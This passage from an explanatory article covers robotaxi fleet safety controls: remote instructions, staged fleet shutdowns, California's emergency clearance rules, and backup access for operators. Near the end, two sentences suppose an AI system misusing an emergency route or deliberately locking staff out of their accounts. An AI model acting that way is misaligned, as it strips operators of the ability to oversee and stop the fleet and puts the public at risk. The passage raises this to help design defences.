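Letting cars reject instructions causes a similar problem, because the safety rules that let a robotaxi reject a harmful instruction from remote assistance can also make it reject a helpful one. Smith speculated that this might have happened in San Francisco, where the cars may have rejected all the assistants' recommendations. Waymo blamed slow replies instead. An operator can reduce the problem by making cars always accept a few low-risk instructions, such as pulling over slowly, but someone may still have to move some cars in person.

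### Stopping a whole fleet

The security agencies' guidance recommends something like an emergency stop button for a software release. Pressing it prevents more vehicles from receiving the new version but doesn't change what any vehicle is doing. Every fleet should have one, since a false alarm would at worst delay an update.

A button that halts the vehicles themselves is much more dangerous, because an attacker who gained control of it could cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan without finding a flaw in any car. But an operator that discovers a lethal fault in its driving software needs a way to take its cars off the road.

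Taking a fleet off the road gradually is safer than halting every car at once. The cars stop accepting passengers, finish their trips if they can drive safely, and park outside traffic lanes, one district at a time. Waymo did much of this when it suspended its service in San Francisco. If the fault makes even a short drive too dangerous, the operator may have to order an immediate halt, and that order should require approval from at least two people who can see where the cars are.

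California's new rules make it harder to cap how many vehicles an operator can command per hour. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and an operator then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates these emergency provisions to July 1, 2026. The rule is a good way to stop robotaxis from obstructing firefighters, but it requires operators to keep a fast way to move many cars at once. Under a cap of 100 vehicles an hour, clearing 300 cars from a disaster area would take three hours.

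An operator can isolate its fleet and still allow emergency orders by keeping the exception narrow. The emergency route could carry only orders to leave a marked area, after a check that the message came from an official. Areas above a set size would need a second approval. An AI system or intruder that misused this route could then disrupt one district but not the whole fleet.

Any emergency control also has to work when the rest of the back end fails. Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own security products to reach their tools, so a network failure could have locked them out of the tools they needed to repair it. The company set up backup access for 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. A fleet operator has the same problem if its staff log in through the system they suspect is compromised, and an AI system that manages their accounts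 could lock them out deliberately. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended emergency plans of this kind for transport, but the department has since disbanded the committee, according to Smith.
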